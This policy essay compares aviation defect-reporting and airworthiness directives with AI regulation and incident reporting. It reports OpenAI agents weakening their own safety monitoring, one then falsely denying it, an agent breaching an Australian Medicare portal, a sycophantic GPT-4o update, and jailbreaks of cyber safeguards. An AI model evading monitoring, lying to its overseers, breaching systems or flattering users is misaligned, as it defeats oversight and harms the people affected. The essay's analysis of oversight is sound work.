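The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs, the technical means of integration, and information on the training and test data. This is closer to a data sheet than to a maintenance manual. An engineer would learn how long a document the model can read, but not which tests to repeat each month, what error rate should lead a customer to stop using the model, or what to recheck after a new version. The documentation goes to those who build systems with the model, so a hospital that buys a finished product has to rely on what the product's provider passes on.

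For high-risk systems, an amending law of July 2026, published by EUR-Lex, is meant to fill part of the gap. The provider of such a system and the company supplying its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. It is unclear how the developer of such a model would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it.

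The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties, nearly all of which concern high-risk systems. A deployer must use such a system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

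These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amending law postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

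Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the people who run or use their systems. Under the Act's amended text, they needn't guarantee any particular level of literacy. An airline, by contrast, has to plan for enough qualified staff and control their competence to a standard that its regulator has agreed.

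The amending law also covers cases where one company makes both the model and the system. The Commission's AI Office supervises most such systems, with exceptions such as AI in medical devices. National authorities still supervise other companies that deploy these systems.

### A hospital's agent cancels a prescription

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions in other software, to tidy its patients' medication lists overnight. A software firm built the agent on an AI developer's model, which the developer hosts. One night the agent cancels the daily blood thinner of a woman recovering from a hip operation. A nurse notices the missing dose the next afternoon.

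The hospital's investigators begin with the log of what the agent sent to the model. Perhaps the drug appeared twice because the ward and the pharmacy had each entered it, and the application told the model to remove duplicates. The model correctly marked one entry for removal, but the application then cancelled both because they shared an order number. The fault would then be in the application, and the software firm could fix it without changing the model.

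Alternatively, the log might show an error-free list and sensible instructions. The surgeon wrote that the drug should be stopped before the operation, and the model treated this as an order to stop it permanently. The investigators send the same input to the same version 200 times and get the wrong answer six times, which suggests the problem is in the model. The software firm might reduce the errors by rewording the instructions, but only the developer can study how training produced them. If the developer has since retired that version, the hospital can't repeat the test. If the hospital has asked the developer not to store patients' data, as many would, the developer also has no record of the original exchange.

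Whichever of these happened, the investigators should also ask why the agent was able to cancel anything when its job was to suggest changes. The hospital's IT department had given it a pharmacist's account because setting up a restricted one would have taken weeks. If the agent had only been able to suggest changes, the same mistake would have put a bad suggestion in a queue.

The hospital required a pharmacist to confirm every cancellation. That night one pharmacist had 340 to confirm, and approved them in batches. Supervision failed even though someone formally applied the rule. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It calls instead for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

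Several of these would probably be true at once in a real incident. A model that is wrong 3% of the time on a difficult note is dangerous mainly when its mistakes go straight into the prescription system. The hospital should start with whatever it can change fastest. The same evening, it can remove the agent's permission to cancel orders, much as an airline can ground one aircraft, while the software firm might need a week for a patch and the developer months for a better model. The hospital should then tell both companies what it learned, through the kind of reporting the next section describes.

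### Could deployers do what airlines do?

It may seem unreasonable to expect a hospital to behave like an airline, since the hospital has no machine-learning engineers, can't see inside the model, and may be running dozens of AI products while treating patients. A dental practice has even fewer resources. IAPP's article finds more basic weaknesses in mid-sized companies, which usually have data-retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs.

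The argument about skill is weaker than it seems. Airlines have qualified staff partly because they would lose their certificates without them. Most deployers need no comparable approval, so it isn't surprising that few have such staff. The hospital could also have prevented two of the four faults without any knowledge of neural networks, because deciding which account an agent gets and how many confirmations one pharmacist can handle is ordinary hospital management.

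Very small deployers need a different arrangement, and aviation has one for private owners, who can have an independent CAMO manage their aircraft. Similarly, a specialist firm could manage AI systems for two hundred dental practices, keeping track of versions, testing updates and restricting permissions. Software suppliers already do some of this, but no regulator approves them for it, and a practice would find it hard to judge whether a firm was competent.

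A better objection is that deployers lack access to the model. An airline can open a panel and measure a crack, but a deployer of a hosted model can only give it inputs and examine its outputs. Having the parameters is of limited help, since even the developer can't read the cause of an error from them. The hospital also can't keep a hosted version running after the developer retires it, while an airline can keep flying an old aircraft as long as it is airworthy. The AI Act partly accounts for this lack of access by requiring deployers to keep logs only when they control them.

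Asking questions is still a good way to detect a fault, even if it can't explain one. The hospital could run 500 old medication lists with known correct answers through the agent every week and after every version change. A rise in errors from five to twenty would be reason enough to switch the agent back to only making suggestions. An airline that finds a cracked bracket doesn't know the cause either, but the designer has told it what to look for, how often to look, and what size of crack should keep the aircraft on the ground.

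Deployers mostly lack that kind of instruction, and Annex XII doesn't oblige developers to provide it. A developer could supply test methods, say which kinds of error to expect, and announce what changed in each version. But it couldn't write the whole programme, because it doesn't know which drugs a particular hospital gives its hip patients.

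## How reports of defects reach the designer and the regulator

A deployer that finds a fault in a model can usually stop using the model, but the developer can't correct a fault it doesn't know about. Aviation law addresses this problem by requiring operators to report defects and designers to run a system for collecting and analyzing the reports.

### What the designer has to collect

If the company that designed the cracked bracket were in Toulouse instead of Canada, it would come under point 21.A.3A of Part 21, which EASA publishes with its own guidance. The holder of a type certificate must maintain a system for collecting, investigating and analysing reports, and must tell every operator it knows of how to send them. Airlines, maintenance firms and suppliers must know of a form or an address for sending reports, but they don't need direct access to the database.

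Besides broken parts, the system has to cover errors, near misses and hazards, including those the company's own staff notice. Under the guidance, staff should be able to report in confidence. A near miss can reveal as much about a design as an accident does. A hydraulic line that bursts while the aircraft is parked at the gate is as weak as one that bursts on landing. The guidance also advises keeping every safety-related report, because its significance may become obvious only later, as it did with the first cracked bracket.

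The designer should also compare what happens in service with what it assumed when it applied for the certificate. These assumptions cover metal fatigue, how often a component will fail, and how well crews will follow procedures. If the designer calculated that no cracks would appear before 60,000 landings and they appear after 20,000, the calculation was wrong, even if none of the cracks was dangerous. The engineers may have used the same method for other parts.

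### When the 72 hours begin

The designer must tell EASA about any occurrence that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition, which broadly means a defect that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must do so within 72 hours of identifying the possible unsafe condition, even if the defect appeared or the airline reported it earlier.

In the bracket case, a mechanic might find the crack on 2 March, and the airline's report might reach Toulouse on 5 March. The engineers look up the earlier cracks, redo the calculation, and conclude on 20 March that the bracket may be too thin. They must then report this to EASA by 23 March. If an engine had burst and damaged the aircraft's main structure, the company would have had to telephone immediately with whatever it knew and send a full written report within the 72 hours.

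By 22 April, 30 days after notifying EASA, the designer should say whether it has confirmed the unsafe condition, what its first investigation found, and what it has done or proposes to do. It should also supply a risk assessment showing whether the aircraft can fly safely until a remedy is ready or needs interim measures. A complete analysis should in principle follow by 23 June, three months after the notification. EASA accepts that some investigations take longer, and warns in its guidance that rushing one to meet the date may harm safety.

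The 72 hours start when the engineers reach a conclusion, which gives them time to think but lets a slow company postpone its own deadline. A company can also reach the wrong conclusion, as Boeing may have done when it judged that bearing failures on the MD-11 did not endanger flight, years before an MD-11 crashed in 2025. The main protection against delay is the duty to analyse reports, which applies as soon as they arrive. If an inspector finds six similar cracks in the files and no sign that anybody compared them, the company has breached that duty, even though the 72 hours never started.

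### The American rules

The American counterpart, 14 CFR 21.3, gives the designer only 24 hours to report, or until Monday if the deadline falls on a weekend. This period also starts when the designer itself "has determined" that a reportable failure has occurred, according to the text reprinted by ARSA (2023), a trade body for repair stations. The rule lists occurrences, including fires caused by a system failure, engine failures and significant structural defects. The designer must report a defect that has caused one of these, or that it determines could cause one.

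The designer doesn't have to report a failure to the FAA if it determines that improper maintenance or use was the cause. This keeps many irrelevant reports out of the FAA's files, but it lets the company with the most to lose decide whose fault a failure was. Under EASA's more careful guidance, even when poor maintenance caused the failure, someone should still check whether the mistake was confined to one aircraft or whether the design or the manual makes it likely across the fleet.

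Operators report separately. A US airline has 96 hours to submit each day's reportable occurrences to the FAA, under section 121.703 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The reports identify the aircraft, the flight, the stage of flight and any emergency procedure the crew used. Under a similar rule in eCFR, smaller operators report the apparent cause, such as wear, a crack, a design deficiency or a staff error. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 gives airline staff 72 hours to report an occurrence to their employer, and the employer another 72 hours to report it to the authority. A European maintenance firm that judges a design problem to be a safety risk must report it to both the type certificate holder and the authority. If the firm can't tell whether there is a risk, it can voluntarily send the report to the holder and let the holder's engineers decide.

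The designer may receive reports of the same crack from the airline, the maintenance firm and the regulator. This duplication is slightly wasteful, but it means the designer may still learn of the crack if one person fails to report it.

### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion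 of damage. The fourth, which does not require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but has a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger improves on EASA's because a developer can't postpone the deadline by declining to conclude that an obvious incident has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers that fail to report could then face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible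 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

The EU's threshold is lower. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The developer then updates the authorities every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final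 report includes a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has detected, including near misses.

Anthropic proposed a 15-day reporting limit in its June framework, with a "reasonable belief" trigger like New York's. The framework's definition of an incident is wider than the states' in one respect, because it would cover the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody had been hurt.

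| Rule | What is reportable | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation, 21.A.3A | A possible unsafe condition | Design approval holder | EASA | 72 hours from identifying it |
| US aviation, 14 CFR 21.3 | A defect that has caused or could cause a listed occurrence | Design approval holder | FAA | 24 hours from determining it |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
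| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | A serious incident | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days from awareness |
| Anthropic's proposal | A critical safety incident, including any theft of parameters | Large developer | A government agency | 15 days from discovery or reasonable belief |

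In California and New York, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also be reported to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The deadlines differ by a factor of fifteen, but the differences in which events must be reported matter more. Aviation rules require a report of six cracked brackets that have hurt nobody. Most of the AI rules require a report only after harm has occurred, and the American ones mostly only after harm so large that it would be in the news before any report arrived. Suppose the hospital patient whose blood thinner an agent cancelled had died of a clot. In Europe the model's developer would have ten days to report the death once it suspected that its model was involved. In California it probably wouldn't have to report the death, because one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm, and a mistaken cancellation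 that a pharmacist approved is hard to classify as a loss of control.

### Who has to tell the developer

The developer would first have to find out about the death, and almost no law requires anyone to report it to them. SB 53 places duties on developers but not deployers, which HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) attributes to the narrowing of an earlier bill. A hospital may report the death through the state's portal, which is open to the public according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the state need not pass the report on to the developer. Developers must also publish a way to contact them. This is the nearest American equivalent of a designer's duty to tell operators where to send reports, although a contact form on a website is easier to overlook than a letter to each airline.

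The European Code goes further. Developers that sign it agree to give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents, and to watch the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Reporting through those channels is still voluntary.

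Only the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems oblige a deployer to report problems to its supplier. The deployer must inform the system's provider of a serious incident "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance defines as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). This deadline is as strict as any in aviation, but like the other high-risk rules it won't apply before December 2027. The report also may not reach the company that trained the model. The hospital's provider is the software firm that built the agent, and the Act requires that firm to report to the authorities but doesn't separately require it to tell the model's developer. The firm might do so anyway because it wants a better model, or it might quietly switch to a competitor's.

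Other deployers would learn little from the reports that do reach regulators. California and New York exempt these reports from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

OpenAI has published more about its models' misbehaviour than these laws appear to require. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases involving its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In the case that was probably the most serious for a government, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The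 prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Whether a 72-hour limit would have brought the news to Canberra in June depends on when OpenAI understood what its agent had done. If its engineers knew in June, a limit of 72 hours, or even fifteen days, would have forced a report months earlier. If they worked it out only in September, while going through old logs, they could have met aviation's deadline without telling anyone before then. In that case the failure was in detection, and the duty to collect and analyse would have been the more useful part of 21.A.3A.

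A deadline also applies only if the incident is reportable. The breach doesn't seem to have killed or injured anyone or done a billion dollars of damage, so under SB 53 it would be reportable only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The same breach of a French health portal would probably have fallen under the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks, and the report would have gone to the AI Office and perhaps to French authorities. No rule in the table requires a developer to tell the owner of a system that its model broke into. Aviation's rules wouldn't have helped much here either, because they are written to warn the product's operators. The Australian government wasn't necessarily a customer, and its position was more like that of a householder whose roof was hit by a falling aircraft part.

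Aviation's standard for what to report might have made more difference in two later cases. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that on 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Under SB 53 the developer can accept the benign explanation, decide that the episode doesn't demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, and file nothing. Under 21.A.3A a designer has to report anything that *may* result in an unsafe condition. It is normal for the designer to have no explanation when it first reports, and it gets 30 days to say whether an unsafe condition did result.

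The OpenAI cases therefore give more reason to copy aviation's low threshold for reporting and its duty to analyse reports than to copy its 72-hour deadline. They also show that a developer that hosts its own models can collect data on near misses if it chooses to.

### What a developer may not look at

Customers often have good reasons to keep developers from seeing their data. A hospital can't send a patient's notes to an AI company just because the company would find them useful, and a bank may have promised its clients that no outsider will read their messages. A developer that kept and read everything would find more defects, but it would also hold a large store of medical and financial records that could be stolen.

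Reporting a defect doesn't require handing over the whole record, though. Aviation reports identify the aircraft and the fault while protecting the person who reports and anyone the report mentions. The hospital could similarly keep the log and send the developer a version with the name, dates and address changed. This is harder than in aviation because a model's answer can depend on small details of its input, so changing a date might make the error disappear. Before sending the altered note, the hospital or its software firm would need to run it through the model many times to check that the model still leaves out the drug at about the same rate.

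Developers can also report without knowing everything. The Code asks them for information to the best of their knowledge, and lets them note in a first report what is missing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports on a model that an unaffiliated company has modified. This is sensible, although it would give an easy excuse to a developer that had arranged not to know. A developer that agrees to a hospital's request to store no data should at least make sure that the hospital is storing some itself.

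### Failures that nobody recognises as defects

Unlike a crack, which stays in the metal until someone looks at it, a model's wrong answer may exist only in a log that a server deletes after 30 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of the incident, so developers should track it beforehand. Signatories of the Code keep what they gather for at least five years.

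Logs don't help if nobody notices a problem. A nurse who finds that a model has misread a surgeon's note may blame bad wording, correct the chart and carry on. It also isn't obvious that the error is a defect, since models are known to make mistakes. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) starts to fill this gap for high-risk systems. It treats some failures that leave no physical trace as malfunctions, and an indirect causal link to the harm is enough for the rules to apply, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The rules could therefore apply even if a pharmacist approved the model's mistaken output before the patient developed a clot. But the guidance still starts from a harm and traces it back to the model.

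Aircraft have invisible failures too. Some airliners carry equipment that makes the vapour in their fuel tanks less likely to ignite. If it stops working, the flight continues as usual and no passenger notices. EASA therefore asks the designer to gather data on the equipment's reliability and to report every six months for the first five years of service, unless the two agree on another procedure. The data can show whether the tanks are flammable more often than the design allows, even if no fire has occurred.

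Developers and deployers could do the same with error rates. Suppose a developer states that its model gets 1% of medication lists wrong. A hospital that runs the weekly test of 500 lists should then see about five errors. Roughly one test in 200 would show twelve or more errors by chance alone, so a hospital that reported every such week would raise a false alarm about once in four years. If forty hospitals ran the test, the developer would get a false alarm about every five weeks, which is tolerable. Three alarms in the same week would be very unlikely to be chance and would suggest a shared cause, perhaps a new version of the model. No hospital would have to decide whether a particular answer was a defect. But the developer would have to publish an expected error rate for a task like the hospital's, and it has little reason to volunteer a number that customers could use to criticize it.

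## How a designer's advice becomes a regulator's order

Once reports from aircraft in service have convinced a designer that its bracket is too thin, the designer has to get a thicker one onto aircraft that belong to other companies. It can't give airlines orders, but it can recommend the change in a service bulletin. If the danger is serious enough, a regulator can make the recommendation binding through an airworthiness directive.

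### Bulletins that operators may decline

Designers sometimes label a bulletin "mandatory" when no directive requires it. EASA encourages them to use the word only if they know that a directive will follow, and to write "highly recommended" otherwise, but it has no legal power to enforce this. Without a directive, the operator or the organisation that manages its maintenance normally decides whether to follow the bulletin, whatever its label. For large aircraft and any aircraft used commercially, that decision must follow a written policy, and the operator must record its reasons for each bulletin. However, if the designer later adds a bulletin's inspections to the manufacturer's maintenance programme, the operator must add them to its own.

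Suppose the bulletin offers the Norwegian airline a thicker bracket that takes two days to fit. The airline plans to sell the aircraft in the spring, so it declines and keeps inspecting the old bracket. That may be sensible, and the designer in Canada can't easily judge because it doesn't know the airline's plans. But letting airlines decline is dangerous when a part's failure could kill people, because an airline that delays saves money while its passengers bear the risk. Some accidents have followed bulletins that operators were free to ignore.

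### What counts as an unsafe condition

Under point 21.A.3B of Part 21, EASA must issue a directive when it has determined that a deficiency in an aircraft, or in something installed on it, has created an unsafe condition, and the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. If a baggage truck cracked a bracket on one aircraft, a mechanic would still have to replace it, but the rule wouldn't require a directive because other aircraft would be unlikely to have the same damage.

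The finding has to rest on factual evidence from service, analysis or tests. EASA recognises three kinds of unsafe condition:

- An event may occur that would kill people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, or would leave the aircraft or its crew much less able to cope. Examples are a large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, and a serious injury to someone on board. The event doesn't count if its probability is within the limit that the certification specifications allow.
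- People outside the aircraft face an unacceptable risk of serious or fatal injury.
- Features meant to limit the harm in a survivable accident, such as emergency exits, don't work as intended.

A regulator can issue a directive even if nobody has been hurt and the designer has broken no rule, and a calculation can be enough evidence. EASA's guidance says that a design that complies with every applicable requirement may still have an unsafe condition, because problems found in service can disprove the assumptions behind its approval, as the early cracks in the brackets did. A directive therefore isn't a penalty, which probably makes it easier for a designer to admit that its design needs one.

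Failures that nobody notices immediately are harder to judge, because the only data come from occasional checks. To be cautious, EASA advises its engineers to assume a higher rate for these failures.

### How EASA writes a directive

EASA's internal procedure *Continuing airworthiness of type design (CAP)* (2024) sets out the steps. An EASA engineer reviews the designer's submission, including its root cause analysis, risk assessment and opinion on whether the aircraft is safe. The engineer can ask for more tests, as long as this doesn't unduly delay a response to the danger. EASA may then issue a directive, publish a bulletin that informs the industry without binding it, or take no action. It can sometimes let the designer correct the fleet through a monitored campaign instead, but must issue a directive if the danger persists.

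If a directive is needed, the designer must propose a remedy and submit it to EASA for approval. EASA can reject a weak proposal but doesn't design the remedy itself, and its staff are supposed to push for a permanent repair over endless repeat inspections. EASA normally publishes a draft of the directive for comment, and airlines may point out, for example, that spare parts would run out within a week. After EASA approves the remedy, the designer must make the instructions available to every known operator or owner, and to anyone else who has to comply and asks for them.

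The directive must state at least the unsafe condition, the aircraft affected, the action required, the time allowed for it, and the date the directive takes effect. The British rule, in the CAA's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives*, has the same list. A directive usually covers every aircraft that could carry the faulty part, including those without it, so that nobody installs one later.

When operators have to act within 25 flight hours, 25 flights or 30 days, consultation takes too long, so EASA would usually issue an emergency directive without asking for comments first. For deadlines up to twice as long, it can issue a final directive immediately and deal with comments afterwards.

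An operator that can make its aircraft equally safe in another way can ask for approval of an alternative method of compliance. For example, it might propose an ultrasound scan that finds the same cracks without removing the bracket. A request for more time doesn't qualify unless something compensates for the delay. The national authority where the aircraft is registered can grant a temporary exemption for urgent and unforeseen operational problems.

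The national authority also enforces directives. EASA issues them but doesn't check individual aircraft for compliance. According to EASA, each State of Registry outside Europe decides which directives apply to its aircraft, and nearly all states adopt those issued by the State of Design. Europe does the same for foreign designs, so an FAA directive on a Boeing aircraft becomes binding in Europe on the day it takes effect, unless EASA decides otherwise.

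### The A320 in November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that copies the records of the US accident investigators. The crew diverted to Tampa. The dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French investigators.

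Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A recent software version, L104, appeared to leave the computer vulnerable to solar radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft usually survive this because several channels do the same calculation and outvote the wrong one, or because the software keeps three copies of important data. Daniels, who worked on landing gear software for the A380, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels didn't check, though he calls this a guess. The official investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

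On 28 November, without waiting for certainty, Airbus sent operators an alert, which is more urgent than an ordinary service bulletin. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told them to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight, either by loading it or by exchanging the computers. It estimated three hours of work, warned that a directive would probably follow that day, and asked each airline to report back within a week of finishing.

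EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) that day, with all five required contents. The unsafe condition was an uncommanded elevator movement that, in the worst case, could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The directive covered listed models of the A319, A320 and A321. It took effect on 29 November at 23:59 UTC, and operators had to replace or modify each affected computer before the next flight after that. An airline could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where it could do the work.

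The same software was more dangerous on some aircraft than on others. Airbus's list included aircraft with L104 and newer engines, but it included those with older engines only if they also had upturned wingtips or a function that reduces the load on the wings. EASA called the listed aircraft Group 1 and the rest Group 2. Group 2 aircraft could keep flying, but nobody was allowed to convert one into a Group 1 aircraft.

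The FAA issued its own emergency directive on 28 November and published it as a rule in January. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the directive covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need work, at $255 each for labour. Industry sources in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft worldwide at about 6,000, more than half the A320-family fleet. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

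The response could be fast partly because the remedy already existed. For newer aircraft, it mostly meant reversing a recent update, which took a few hours at most (ch-aviation, *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, 2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware. L103+ had also already been used in service, whereas a newly written correction would have needed testing and might have introduced new faults.

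In this case the emergency order came before the service bulletins, which Airbus published in December. In July 2026, after a two-week consultation, EASA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which accepted the bulletins as a way to comply and allowed suitable newer computers as well as L103+. Regulators had ordered work on thousands of aircraft because of one incident without serious injuries, a preliminary analysis and a worst case that had not happened.

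### OpenAI takes back an update

An AI developer that hosts its own model can correct it directly, without needing operators to carry out the fix. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

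The correction was about as fast as the A320 correction and reached far more users, none of whom had to do anything. But OpenAI alone had decided whether the fault was serious. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its other evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. If it had still preferred the trial data a week later, no regulator would have had a procedure for ordering it to restore the earlier version.

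Automatic corrections can also cause trouble. A hospital might have tested its medication agent on the new version and found that it handled surgeons' notes better than the old one. If the developer switches back overnight, the old errors return and the hospital may not know why. A short public notice naming the affected version, the replacement and the time of the change would let the hospital repeat its tests before the next night's run.

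A correction made on the developer's own servers also doesn't reach licensed or downloaded copies. For those, the developer would need something like a service bulletin, and a regulator would need something like a directive.

### When would a model be unsafe?

The hospital's medication agent seems to meet the first part of EASA's definition. In tests, the model misread a surgeon's note six times in 200, and a patient who misses a blood thinner can die. In aviation, the next step would be to compare the probability with the limit in the certification specifications, but no such limit exists for models. Every general-purpose model makes mistakes that could conceivably kill someone, so without a limit a regulator would have to call all of them unsafe or decide each case by instinct.

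The danger depends on what a model is connected to, so a single limit for the model wouldn't work either. Following the A320 directive, a regulator could sort uses of the hospital's model into two groups. Group 1 would be every agent that can cancel a prescription without a person checking that particular cancellation, and Group 2 would be every other use. Operators of Group 1 agents would have 48 hours to return to the previous version or remove the agent's permission to cancel. Group 2 operators could keep using the new version but couldn't add that permission. An advertising agency using the same model wouldn't have to change anything. A hospital that wanted to keep the new version could propose an alternative method, perhaps having one pharmacist review no more than forty cancellations a shift, each on its own screen.

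The requirement that the condition be likely to exist elsewhere is easier to meet for an AI model than for an aircraft, because all copies of a model version are identical. If the fault is in the model, other hospitals with similar notes probably have it too.

EASA's third kind of unsafe condition is a protective feature that doesn't work. A close equivalent in AI is a failure of the filters or monitoring around a model. When OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, that would have qualified, even though no accident followed. A new jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards, might also qualify. But people keep finding jailbreaks, and a regulator that treated each one as an unsafe condition would be issuing directives constantly.

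Aviation's practice of comparing service experience with what the designer assumed at certification would help AI regulators. Suppose a developer told the regulator at release that a specialist needed fifty hours to get past the model's protections against designing cyberattacks. If someone then posts a one-paragraph prompt that gets past them in a minute, the assumption has failed, and the regulator has a reason to act that doesn't depend on its opinion of jailbreaks in general. Developers would have to state such assumptions in advance, with numbers.

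Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* recommends using computing power only as a first screen, combined with tests for dangerous capabilities, detection of significant changes after training, and incident reports. These are the right kinds of evidence for a finding, but someone still has to decide how bad a result must be to justify one. For instance, a test may show that a model can find software vulnerabilities, an ability that helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

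### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

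The Commission may start with a structured dialogue in which the developer of a model with systemic risk offers its own remedy, and the Commission can make that offer binding. It thus uses the developer's knowledge in the same way that EASA uses the designer's under 21.A.3B.

But Article 93 applies to the developer, while an airworthiness directive binds whoever flies the aircraft. This hardly matters for a hosted model, but if a bank runs a licensed copy on its own computers, the developer can satisfy a request by publishing a corrected version, and the bank can keep using the old one without disobeying the Commission. A recall of an open-weight model could remove it from the developer's website but not from the computers of people who already have it.

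Aviation has faced a version of this problem with orphan aircraft. Some still fly in Europe under special specifications, although EASA no longer writes new ones. If such an aircraft turns out to be unsafe and nobody has enough information to design a repair, EASA may have to issue a directive that grounds the fleet. Grounding is harsh on the owners, but it can work because each aircraft is registered and has an owner whom an inspector can find.

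The threshold is also higher than in aviation, where six cracked brackets can justify a directive. A model's mistakes in six hospitals would probably not amount to a systemic risk for the whole EU.

### The order of June 2026

The United States acted first, using export control law, which was written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The company shut both off for all customers to be certain of complying, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

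Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities. It called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's legal note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (statement quoted in Willison, 2026).

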